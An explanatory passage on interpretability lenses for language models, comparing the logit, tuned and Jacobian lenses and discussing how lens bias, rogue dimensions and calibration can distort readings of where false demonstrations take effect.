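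*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) calls differences of this kind "representational dialect" and checks for them with a restricted tuned lens, which can only rescale and shift each dimension separately. The restriction keeps the lens from learning the task itself. But the lens also can't mix dimensions, so it can't undo a general rotation. Some information may be unreadable with any lens of this kind.

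Drift makes it harder to interpret the critical layer, where accuracy under true and false demonstrations separates. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens showed useful intermediate content only from about 62% of the model's depth, while a related lens that corrects for drift showed some from about 38%. Smaller models evidently differ, since the critical layer in Pythia-6.9B is layer 9 of 32. But in any model, if the lens can't decode the early layers, the two accuracy curves will stay together there even if the demonstrations have already had an effect, so the point where they separate could partly reflect where the lens starts to work.

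### Rogue dimensions

Some layers contain a few dimensions with far greater variance than the rest, known as rogue dimensions. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from that layer on. They can distort a lens reading because normalisation divides the whole vector by its size.

A single extreme value can make the logit lens favour the wrong token. For example, a state might have 1,600 dimensions with values of about 1 in magnitude, and so a root-mean-square size of about 1. From those values, the lens might give "cat" a two-logit lead over "dog". If one value then rises to 400, the root-mean-square size becomes about 10. Normalisation now shrinks the ordinary values to about 0.1 and the lead for "cat" to 0.2 logits, but leaves the extreme value at about 40. If the unembedding rows for "dog" and "cat" differ by only 0.02 in that dimension, the extreme value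 can give "dog" an extra 0.8 logits, putting it ahead by 0.6. If later layers cancel the extreme value, this shift towards "dog" doesn't affect the model's answer.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, examined 25 models and found large differences between families. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a few components account for at least 90% of the variance in the middle layers, and the variance spreads out again only in the last few layers. Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2 don't have this bottleneck. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 despite the bottleneck, so rogue dimensions don't necessarily explain every bad reading.

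Extreme values directly affect a logit lens reading only when they occur at the token position being decoded, so researchers should measure them there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced these values in Qwen3-4B to one layer, where the first token's activations suddenly grow and then persist through the residual stream. Studies of in-context errors usually apply the lens at the last token, so a huge value at the first token doesn't enter the reading directly.

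A cleaner architecture may not remove these extreme values. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a protected channel used only for producing the answer, and the extreme values reappeared in that channel, again at the start token.

Outliers can also make an uninformative lens score well. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, tested a lens based on the average effect of an earlier state on the final one. One version scored well, but its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts. The post traced the weights behind this result to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. Common tokens did well on the metric whether or not the lens had extracted anything from the prompt.

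### A bias towards some words

All of these distortions can make the lens favour some vocabulary items over others. To measure the overall effect, Belrose and colleagues averaged the model's final predictions over a large body of text, which gives each token $v$ an average probability $p(v)$. They did the same for the lens at layer $\ell$ to get $q_\ell(v)$. The bias of the lens is the KL divergence between the two averages:

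$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

This measure is zero when the lens gives every token the same average probability as the model does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At four bits, the lens gives tokens on average a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them, where the average is geometric and weighted by how often the model predicts each token. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, or about half a per cent.

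If a lens always underrates some word at layer 10, anyone who knows this can predict, before seeing the prompt, that the word's probability will rise in later layers. A rational agent's beliefs don't move in predictable directions, so Belrose and colleagues caution against treating a biased trajectory as a belief that the model revises in response to evidence.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, show that the logit lens greatly underestimates common tokens in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. Its top choice there tends to come from outside the thousand most common tokens, probably because tens of thousands of tokens fall outside that group and an uninformative reading usually picks one of them. The bias shrinks with depth. If the wrong label is a more common word than the right one, it could overtake the right one as the bias fades, producing a crossover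 unrelated to the demonstrations.

However, a lens can have low bias and still give a poor reading. One that always returned the model's average word frequencies, whatever the prompt, would have a bias of zero.

### Failures in particular models

In BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returns the token the model has just read. Belrose and colleagues found this echo in more than half of the layers. If the lens returns "negative" at the word "Negative" in a demonstration, it might therefore only be echoing the input. At the end of a few-shot prompt, where the last token is usually a colon, an echo would rank the colon first, but the comparison between the labels might still be usable.

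Part of the explanation might be that some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. The residual stream then starts as the input token's own row of the unembedding, which gives that token a high score. But GPT-2 also shares its matrix, and nostalgebraist's original post, *interpreting GPT*, reports that its early layers almost never look like the input. After one layer, the decoded distribution was closer to the final output than to the input token.

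Sharing the matrix makes early layers harder to decode. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, used the tuned lens to compare two training runs of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the lens's prediction differed from the final output by about 9.2 bits in the model with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits in the one with separate matrices. The runs used different versions of the training data, so the matrix may not explain the whole gap, but comparisons in two other model families showed the same pattern. One is Qwen3, whose models share the matrix up to 4 billion parameters and use separate matrices from 8 billion up. Lens results on a small Qwen3 model may therefore not carry over to a larger one.

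GPT-Neo-2.7B also shares its matrix, while the similar Pythia models don't. That can hardly explain a failure lasting until layer 21, because the effect in Lopardo and colleagues' comparison is clearest in the early layers. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried a repair that keeps the model's last layer as part of the lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}\big(h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)\big).$$

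The last layer may convert a state into the format that the unembedding expects, so one repair is to run an earlier layer's state through the last layer before applying the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues describe this repair as only partly successful. Their GPT-Neo example already includes it and still has no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The repair also makes the reading harder to interpret, because the last layer receives a state it would never normally get. If its attention heads can copy labels from the demonstrations, a false label might appear in the reading of a layer that had not yet used that label.

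A model's tokenizer can make the lens output hard to interpret even if the lens decodes the model's states well. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-2-13B to illustrate how a model converts words between scripts, because its tokenizer keeps Devanagari characters whole. Llama-3's tokenizer splits them into bytes, so the lens outputs fragments. When a label is split this way, no single token's logit represents it, and two labels may begin with the same token.

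The choice of lens doesn't always change a study's conclusions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when open models can explain closed ones, repeated an analysis of yes-or-no questions with tuned lenses and found no sign of a significant effect. The check covered 100 prompts, one training seed and a sparse selection of layers.

### How a biased lens produces a false diagnosis

Suppose a model has to name the animal in a description, and its middle layer holds no information about which animal it is. For any of the reasons above, the lens gives "dog" a constant advantage of 0.8 logits over "cat" at that layer. Between these two words, "dog" therefore has a probability of 0.69 on every item. False demonstrations lead the final layer to answer "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats.

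| Items scored | Accuracy at the middle layer | Accuracy at the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs only | 100% | 0% |
| Cats only | 0% | 0% |
| Equal numbers of each | 50% | 0% |

A study that used only dog items would find perfect accuracy in the middle and none at the end. This looks exactly like a right answer that the late layers overturned, although the model never had one to overturn. It also doesn't take much bias. If both words are equally common in the model's usual output, an offset of 0.8 amounts to only 0.11 bits on the measure above. (The 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo are spread over a whole vocabulary, so they don't tell us the offset between any two labels.)

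Something similar happens on real tasks. Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B four demonstrations of sentiment classification and tracked the average rank of each label. "Positive" ranked higher until the last layer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, option A ranked somewhat higher in the middle layers. These readings came from the tuned lens, so they may well reflect a default answer in the model itself. If the test included only favourable reviews, a default of "positive" would wrongly look like knowledge about each review.

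### What the controls can and can't settle

Using equal numbers of dog and cat items exposes the false diagnosis, because a constant preference helps on one class as much as it hurts on the other. But an accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that the layer contains no information about the animal. Suppose the middle layer distinguishes the animals, adding 0.5 to the lead of "dog" on dog items and subtracting 0.5 on cat items. With the offset of 0.8, the lens shows leads of 1.3 and 0.3. "Dog" beats "cat" on every item, so accuracy is 50%, even though the leads separate the two classes perfectly.

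A positive control helps with this problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested whether a trained behaviour involving poison and fish was absent from one internal vector. It first applied the lens to another vector that had to encode the behaviour, and found ten relevant tokens among the top hundred at layer 32. That makes the behaviour's absence from the tested vector more credible at layer 32, but an earlier layer would need its own control.

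Reversing the labels tests whether a reading follows the word or the rule in the prompt. The reversed demonstrations call dogs "cat" and cats "dog". The table shows what the lens would return in three simple cases.

| What determines the reading | Dog, usual labels | Cat, usual labels | Dog, reversed labels | Cat, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant preference for "dog" | dog | dog | dog | dog |
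| The animal's ordinary name | dog | cat | dog | cat |
| The rule in the demonstrations | dog | cat | cat | dog |

On dog items alone, reversing the demonstrations can't distinguish a constant preference for "dog" from real knowledge of the animal, since either would produce "dog" throughout. The test also needs balanced items. Even then, the reversed demonstrations change the state that the lens reads, and the offset may change with it.

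Matched prompts keep the final item the same and vary only the demonstrations. Let $m$ be the margin that an undistorted reading would show, and $b_\ell$ the offset of the lens at layer $\ell$. Subtracting the readings under true and false demonstrations gives

$$(m_{\text{true}} + b_\ell) - (m_{\text{false}} + b_\ell) = m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}.$$

The offset cancels when we subtract one margin from the other, so the difference is good evidence that the demonstrations have had an effect by this layer, but it doesn't show which answer is ahead. Suppose the lens shows a margin of 1.3 for a dog item, and 0.3 when the demonstrations are false. If there is no offset, the right answer leads under both prompts. If the offset is 0.8, the real margins are 0.5 and −0.5, and the false demonstrations have already put the wrong answer ahead. The difference is 1.0 in both cases, but the crossover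 layer differs. The offset doesn't cancel if it depends on the demonstrations, for example because they alter a rogue dimension.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses a matched word as its control instead of a matched prompt. The study looks for traces of an agent's original premise after the agent has yielded to a majority. It measures how often the relevant name ranks in the top 100 tokens across a band of layers chosen in advance, then subtracts the rate for a control name. The subtraction removes a general tendency to rank such names highly, but it would not remove a preference for one particular name. Choosing the band in advance prevents a search for the layer with the most favorable result.

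Per-layer calibration corrects an offset by moving the threshold for each answer. In a balanced set, the median correction described earlier counts a dog item as correct if the lead of "dog" is above its median. For the middle layer with leads of 1.3 and 0.3, the median is 0.8, and calibration raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Halawi and colleagues calibrated their main results, so a constant preference in the lens can't by itself explain why GPT-J did better after layer 16 than at the end. Drift could still have affected the comparison.

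The trouble is that calibration removes any constant preference, including one that belongs to the model. Suppose that the prompt has biased the final layer towards "cat" by 0.8 logits, so that it answers "cat" every time. (Later experiments with one-sided prompts study this kind of fixation on a label.)

| Layer | Lead of "dog" on dog items | Lead of "dog" on cat items | Ordinary accuracy | Calibrated accuracy |
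|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.3 | 0.3 | 50% | 100% |
| Final | −0.3 | −1.3 | 50% | 100% |

The calibrated curve is flat at 100%, although the model gets every dog wrong. Calibration corrected a fault in the lens at the middle layer, but at the final layer it removed the error under study from the curve.

It is safer to estimate the offset on unrelated text, by comparing the lens's average logits at each layer with the model's final logits, and then subtract it from the readings on the test prompts. The offset is zero at the last layer, so the bias towards "cat" remains visible there. This method assumes that the offset is the same in ordinary text as in a few-shot prompt. It also cannot correct for a rotation, because it only subtracts a constant, so the tuned lens learns both a matrix and a constant for each layer.

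## How does the tuned lens correct the reading?

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a learned correction to each layer's state before the model's unembedding turns that state into a prediction. It gives readable predictions even in the many layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens does not.

### From a constant to a translator

The first step puts back the average update that the logit lens leaves out. Instead of setting the later updates to zero, Belrose and colleagues replace them with a constant vector $b_\ell$, learned separately for each layer:

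$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

In the earlier example, an offset of 0.8 gave "dog" a lead of 1.3 on dog items and 0.3 on cat items. A constant that lowers the lead of "dog" by 0.8 changes these leads to 0.5 and −0.5, so the lens ranks the right animal first on both kinds of item.

Because a constant can't undo a rotation, the second step adds a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which gives the full formula:

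$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Together, $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the translator for layer $\ell$. In the rotation example, the earlier layer stored a dog as (0, 1) and a cat as (−1, 0), and the logit lens ranked "cat" first for both. One matrix turns both states back to the form that the unembedding expects:

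$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix can also shrink a rogue dimension before normalisation, so that one extreme value no longer dominates the rest. According to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, the software package that the research organisations FAR and EleutherAI built for the method, representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched" between layers. The matrix corrects rotation and stretching, and the constant corrects shifts.

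Reusing the unembedding keeps the number of trained parameters fairly small. In the largest GPT-2, each layer's translator has about 2.6 million (a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix plus 1,600 constants), while a new unembedding for that layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings also needed more training steps and larger batches, and often predicted worse in the end.

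### Training without labels

Training needs only ordinary text, because the model's own final distribution is the target. If $p(x)$ is the model's final distribution for the next token after text $x$, and $q_\ell(x)$ is the one that the tuned lens gives at layer $\ell$, training looks for the translator that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q_\ell(x)\big)\big].$$

This is the same KL divergence used to measure the bias of the logit lens, but here it is calculated between the two distributions at each position and then averaged, rather than calculated between two averaged distributions.

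Belrose and colleagues argue that training on this target does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. Unlike a probe trained on correct labels, a translator scores better only by predicting the model's output more closely.

The target includes the model's mistakes. In the three-layer example, the lens gave "positive" a probability of 0.73 after layer 2, and the model's final probability was 0.38. Considering only the two labels, the loss is

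$$0.38\log_2\frac{0.38}{0.73}+0.62\log_2\frac{0.62}{0.27}\approx 0.39\text{ bits}.$$

The lens would have had zero loss if it had returned 0.38, even though "Positive" was the right answer. A tuned-lens reading is therefore best understood as an estimate of the final output, made from one layer's state. Barez and colleagues see this as a limitation because the estimate may leave out what the layer is computing. The next section examines this objection.

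Every translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens and the logit lens are the same before training. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million in total, with the model's own weights frozen. *LatentLens* (2026), a study of how language models represent images, uses nearly the same training procedure and notes that weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) pulls each translator back towards the identity. The tuned lens therefore differs from the logit lens only as far as the training text supports.

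A full set of translators takes under an hour to train on one machine with eight A40 GPUs, and Belrose and colleagues have released trained sets for the most commonly used models. Where possible, they trained the translators on text held out from the model's own pretraining. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public held-out set, so for those models they used a held-out set from the Pile, a large public text collection.

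### What the correction improves

Belrose and colleagues compared the lenses on 16.4 million tokens of text that they had not used to train the translators. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when predictions fit the text better. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. In all the model families they tested, up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It was also much less biased towards particular words.

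In BLOOM-560M, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens whether or not both kept the model's last layer. So the translator improves the reading beyond what the older fix of running the state through the last layer achieves.

A translator that lowers perplexity may be doing some of the later layers' work as well as correcting the format. Belrose and colleagues examined this indirectly by applying each translator in Pythia 12B to the states of other layers. The resulting rise in prediction error, which they called the transfer penalty, was generally low, especially between nearby layers, as one would expect if the format changes gradually with depth.

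The penalty was also higher between layers whose covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). This fits the idea that translators correct representational drift but doesn't prove it, because layers that are far apart differ in many ways, any of which could raise the penalty.

Rogue dimensions made the penalties asymmetric. Translators trained on layers with rogue dimensions did worse on layers without them than the reverse, perhaps because these translators depended on the extreme values in those dimensions.

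Translators can also work across related models. Belrose and colleagues trained translators on LLaMA 13B and combined them with the unembedding of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. They then compared this lens with one trained on Vicuna itself. On general web text, the lens with LLaMA's translators was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On chat conversations, they found no significant difference.

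Reusing a model's translators on its fine-tuned version saves time and also makes the two models easier to compare. Suppose a researcher finds that a false label takes effect at a different layer after fine-tuning. If the same translators were used on both models, the difference can't be due to two lenses having learned different corrections.

### False demonstrations in more models

Halawi and colleagues' experiment depended on the logit lens, so it couldn't cover models on which that lens works badly. Belrose and colleagues repeated it with the tuned lens on three of these models: BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. On SICK, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, calibrated accuracy under false demonstrations peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer of each model, then fell to chance by the final layer. They report that in most of their models and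 tasks, some intermediate layer did better than the final one under false demonstrations.

This makes it less likely that overthinking is an artefact of the logit lens. The two lenses distort readings in different ways, and the tuned lens was fitted to agree with the final layer, so if anything it should make an intermediate layer look more like the final layer.

The effect on SICK is modest, though. The dataset has three labels, so chance accuracy is about 0.33, and the peaks are only 7 to 12 percentage points higher than chance. Choosing the best of two or three dozen layers after seeing the results also inflates a peak somewhat, but noise alone doesn't easily explain a similar rise and fall in all three models.

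In their main evaluation, Belrose and colleagues kept GPT-Neo's last layer as part of the tuned lens. If they did the same here, that layer could have added false labels to the early readings, as in the logit lens repair described earlier. That would more likely have hidden an early right answer than created one. The replication concerns the accuracy curves, so it doesn't test whether false induction heads are responsible in these models.

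### How much does the choice of lens matter?

When the logit lens already works fairly well on a model, the two lenses can give different results for how much a layer contains but roughly the same result for where the prediction forms. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied both lenses to GPT-2 Small on about 205,000 tokens of encyclopedia text. The table shows how often each lens ranked the actual next token first at each of the twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11.

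| State after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

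The gap between the two lenses is widest after layer 6, at 8.2 points, and disappears at the last layer, where both return the model's actual output. In the first few layers, the tuned lens is right two to three times as often as the logit lens, but some of that gain may come from favouring common words.

With both lenses, accuracy rises fastest across layers 7 to 9. It first exceeds half its final value after layer 7 with the tuned lens and after layer 8 with the logit lens. A one-layer difference would hardly matter for a measure like the critical layer, which is also based on a halfway point.

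Oskin reports a much larger shift in the specially designed 12-layer transformer. The tuned lens raised average decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. The model completed the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". With the logit lens, related words such as "best" and "worst" appeared only from layer 9. With the tuned lens, related words appeared six layers earlier, with "worst" among the top words promoted by the layer 3 MLP and "opposite" among those promoted by the layer 5 MLP.

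This figure of six layers comes from a single, very famous sentence. Oskin also took the logit lens readings at the last token but took each tuned-lens reading at whichever position gave the most relevant result, so some of the shift may be due to the choice of position. "Worst" became the top prediction only in the last few layers, and the two lenses differ much less on when the model settles on its answer than on when that answer first appears.

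Two other studies found that the choice of lens hardly affected their results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. At each step of the reasoning, they used the logit lens to check whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. Tuned lenses gave the same result on this check at least 99.2% of the time in four combinations of model and dataset.

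Two lenses can easily agree on a yes-or-no result of this kind even when their probabilities differ. If the logit lens gives the answer a probability of 0.02 and the tuned lens gives it 0.15, both count as "no". Li and colleagues also trained their translators on only 30 examples, although a translator for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, has nearly 17 million parameters. If training started from the identity, so few examples may have left the tuned lens close to the logit lens.

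Agreement between the lenses also doesn't show that either is right. Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a state into another prompt and has the model put the state's content into words. In the middle layers, the two methods agreed on only 75.6% of steps. In the other 24.4%, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens did not.

The other study is *Surrogate Fidelity*, whose tuned-lens check was mentioned earlier. It measured the depth at which different models start to agree on how much each sentence of a passage affects a yes-or-no answer. Agreement was low through roughly the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. An error of a layer or two would not change a conclusion that broad.

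The choice of lens affects the crossover layer more when the margin changes slowly with depth. Suppose the true margin falls steadily and the logit lens overstates it by 0.8 logits. If the margin falls by 2 logits per layer, the offset delays the crossover by less than half a layer. If it falls by 0.2 logits per layer, the delay is four layers. Running both lenses is therefore worthwhile when the readings change gradually, or when the claim is about one exact layer.

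### Lenses for larger models

A translator's matrix grows with the square of the model's width, which makes a full set expensive for the largest models. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce this cost by learning only a restricted change to the identity:

$$A_\ell = I + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,U_\ell V_\ell.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed scale, $V_\ell$ reduces a state of width $d$ to $r$ numbers, and $U_\ell$ expands them back to width $d$. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 64$, the translator has about 530,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

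The smaller lens loses some accuracy, mostly in the early layers. In GPT-2 Small, its average KL divergence from the final output was 0.600, compared with 0.543 for the full version. The two versions agreed on the top token 56.7% of the time at the first layer, 88.8% at the last, and 70.3% on average. Two tuned lenses with the same target can therefore give different early readings, so an early crossover should be checked with more than one.

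Pettyjohn and colleagues also tried cutting a fully trained translator down to the restricted form. This raised its last-layer KL divergence by 54%, whereas a translator trained in that form from the start came within 7% of the full one. Apparently, very different matrices can give almost equally good predictions, because they only have to agree on the states the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. The matrix that training finds is one of many workable corrections, so we can't assume it is the model's own map from one layer to another.

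The second saving is in computing the loss, which normally involves the whole vocabulary at every position. One shortcut uses only the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probabilities. Using the top 256 tokens reduced peak memory for GPT-2 Small from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes. But the results were worse in the early layers. With the top 512 tokens, the average KL divergence over the first four layers was 1.63, compared with 1.02 for the full loss.

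A second shortcut keeps the 256 most likely tokens and adds 256 random draws from the rest, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average. This used 8.2 gigabytes and lowered the early figure to 1.06. It is the better choice for studying in-context errors, partly because it handles early layers better. The first shortcut also leaves labels outside the top tokens out of the loss at that position, so the loss there doesn't penalize the lens for scoring them far too high.

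With these savings, Pettyjohn and colleagues trained 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, covering attention and MLP layers as well as the residual stream. These lenses could help separate a shift caused by attention from one caused by an MLP, although they found that the component where a behaviour is most visible is not always the best place to change it. For the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, they ran only eight training steps, enough to show that training is possible at this size but far too few to produce a usable lens.

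### What a translator cannot correct

A translator learns how states relate to final predictions in its training text, and ordinary text contains few prompts with forty mislabelled film reviews. On such a prompt, the late layers may do something the translator was not trained to predict. Its reading is then closer to what the model would normally output from a similar state than to what the model outputs on this prompt.

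One remedy is to train the translator on prompts from the task itself. *Surrogate Fidelity* did this, using yes-or-no questions separate from the ones it tested. But if the demonstrations are false, this can hide the effect under study. Suppose every training prompt has permuted labels and the model has learned to answer "negative" to favourable reviews. The translator can then lower its loss by mapping a state that encodes a favourable review straight to "negative". It would show the wrong answer as soon as the review's sentiment is readable, even in a layer that the false labels have not yet affected. A translator trained on correctly labelled prompts would map the same state to "positive".

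Researchers can avoid this by using the same set of translators for both kinds of prompt. Any difference between the readings must then come from the states. Training the translators on ordinary text, or on an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt, also prevents them from learning the labelling rule of either kind.

The correction is also limited by the quality of its target, the model's final output. *LatentLens* tested both lenses at positions where a language model processes parts of an image instead of words. Across four combinations of language model and image encoder, the tuned lens produced a higher share of interpretable readings than the logit lens in one, by 1.8 percentage points, and a lower share in the other three. This is probably because the model has no meaningful next word to predict in the middle of an image, so its output there is a poor target for training the translator.

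The tuned lens also has a limit that more or better training text can't remove. A translator is an affine map, which can weight and add up the information in a state but can't make the effect of one fact depend on another. Suppose a layer stores two facts separately. The first, $s$, is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The second, $r$, is 1 if the demonstrations use the usual labels and −1 if they reverse them. A model that follows the demonstrations answers "positive" when $s$ and $r$ are equal and "negative" when they differ.

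Ignoring normalisation, any translator gives "positive" a lead over "negative" of the form $as + br + c$. To match the model, this lead must be positive in the two cases where $s$ and $r$ are equal and negative in the other two. The leads in each pair add up to $2c$, so $c$ would have to be both above and below zero, which means no translator can match the model in all four cases.

A translator trained on ordinary text, where "positive" nearly always means favourable, would give "positive" at this layer for every favourable review, regardless of the demonstrations. The state already contains everything needed for the reversed answer, but the lens won't show that answer until a later layer combines the two facts. In such a case, the crossover marks the layer where the model applies the false rule, which may be well after the layer where it picked up the rule.

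## Does a lens show what the model has computed or where it will end up?

The tuned lens can show a model's final answer before the model has computed it. Each translator is trained to predict the final output, so it can use anything in a state that correlates with the answer. The lens can also miss information in a state that later layers use. When demonstrations mislead a model, the lens can therefore show the wrong answer several layers too early or show it too late.

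### How a translator can skip ahead

Suppose a prompt asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". At an early layer, the state may contain only a cue that the answer will be a colour. The loss is then lowest if the lens returns the average of the model's final distributions over all training texts with that cue. If "red" has the highest average probability, the lens ranks "red" first, and it would do the same for a question about Neptune.

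Once the state also contains Mars, a translator can add the two cues together. The numbers below are logits.

| Source | "red" | "blue" | "planet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue that the answer is a colour | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Mars | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The lens now gives the right answer for a sensible reason, but the model itself may not have put the two facts together yet.

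*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier, criticises the tuned lens for tending to "skip ahead" in this way. On a question with the steps "Mars" and "red", the tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but nothing readable before 58%. On a poem where the next token was a line break, the tuned lens returned whitespace. Intermediate words such as "Mars" did appear in the tuned lens's output at some layers, but they ranked below predictions of the model's output.

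Two features of the tuned lens limit the problem. Its translator is affine, so it can't produce an answer that depends on how two facts interact, as in the earlier example of reversed labels. Its training also never uses the correct answers, so if "red" appears early, the state must contain something that this model tends to follow with "red". The lens can still show an answer before the model has computed it, because the sum in the table is affine and the state can contain enough to predict what the model will usually output.

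The model may also find the answer by a similar sum. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic invited, considers whether a model might reach "Paris" by adding a general French direction to a "capital city" direction. If so, an early "Paris" from the tuned lens would be less of a mistake. The reviewer thinks Claude is unlikely to work this way, because swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the output more than swapping the answer did.

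### What skipping ahead does to a diagnosis

Suppose an attention head at layer 20 copies the false label "negative" to the last position. At layer 8, the state contains only a cue that usually comes before "negative" in the translator's training text. The tuned lens could then rank "negative" first from layer 8, twelve layers before the head copies it. A researcher who trusted this crossover would look for the fault around layer 8, and might wrongly conclude that late attention did not contribute to the error.

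The Mars example gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. The tuned lens and the logit lens differ in that example by at least 20% of the model's depth, which would be five or six layers in GPT-J.

Skipping ahead can also make it look as if the model had the right answer. A translator trained on ordinary text tends to show "positive" for any favourable review. When the false label arrives at layer 20, the trajectory changes from "positive" to "negative", although the model may never have started to form that first answer.

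### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction, the Jacobian lens, which measures how a layer's state affects the output instead of learning to predict the output. A very small change to one number in the state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at that position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final state changes with the $j$-th number of the earlier state.

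This matrix differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

To read a state, they multiply it by this average matrix and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

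If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Other matrices can rotate and rescale the state, as a tuned lens translator does.

The false label at layer 20 shows how the two corrections differ. The tuned lens uses the cue at layer 8 because the cue predicts "negative". In the Jacobian lens, the cue contributes nothing to "negative" if strengthening it slightly doesn't change what the head at layer 20 copies. The invited review makes a similar point about regression, which finds the final state that usually accompanies a concept, including whatever later layers tend to derive from that concept. A very small change is less likely to trigger those later steps.

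This advantage depends on how real states behave. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows how the Jacobian lens relates to the best linear readout and where the two differ. Stein's lemma implies that if the states were Gaussian and the output depended only on them, the average Jacobian would equal the least-squares regression slope. A lens based on effects and one based on prediction would then use the same matrix. Neither condition holds exactly in a transformer, because the states have extreme values and the output also depends on earlier positions.

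### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt that each require a known intermediate concept. The concept was a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output, and they checked how high each lens ranked it at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and larger on arithmetic, poetry, typing errors and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last, and found almost none of the concepts in the word association and poetry prompts.

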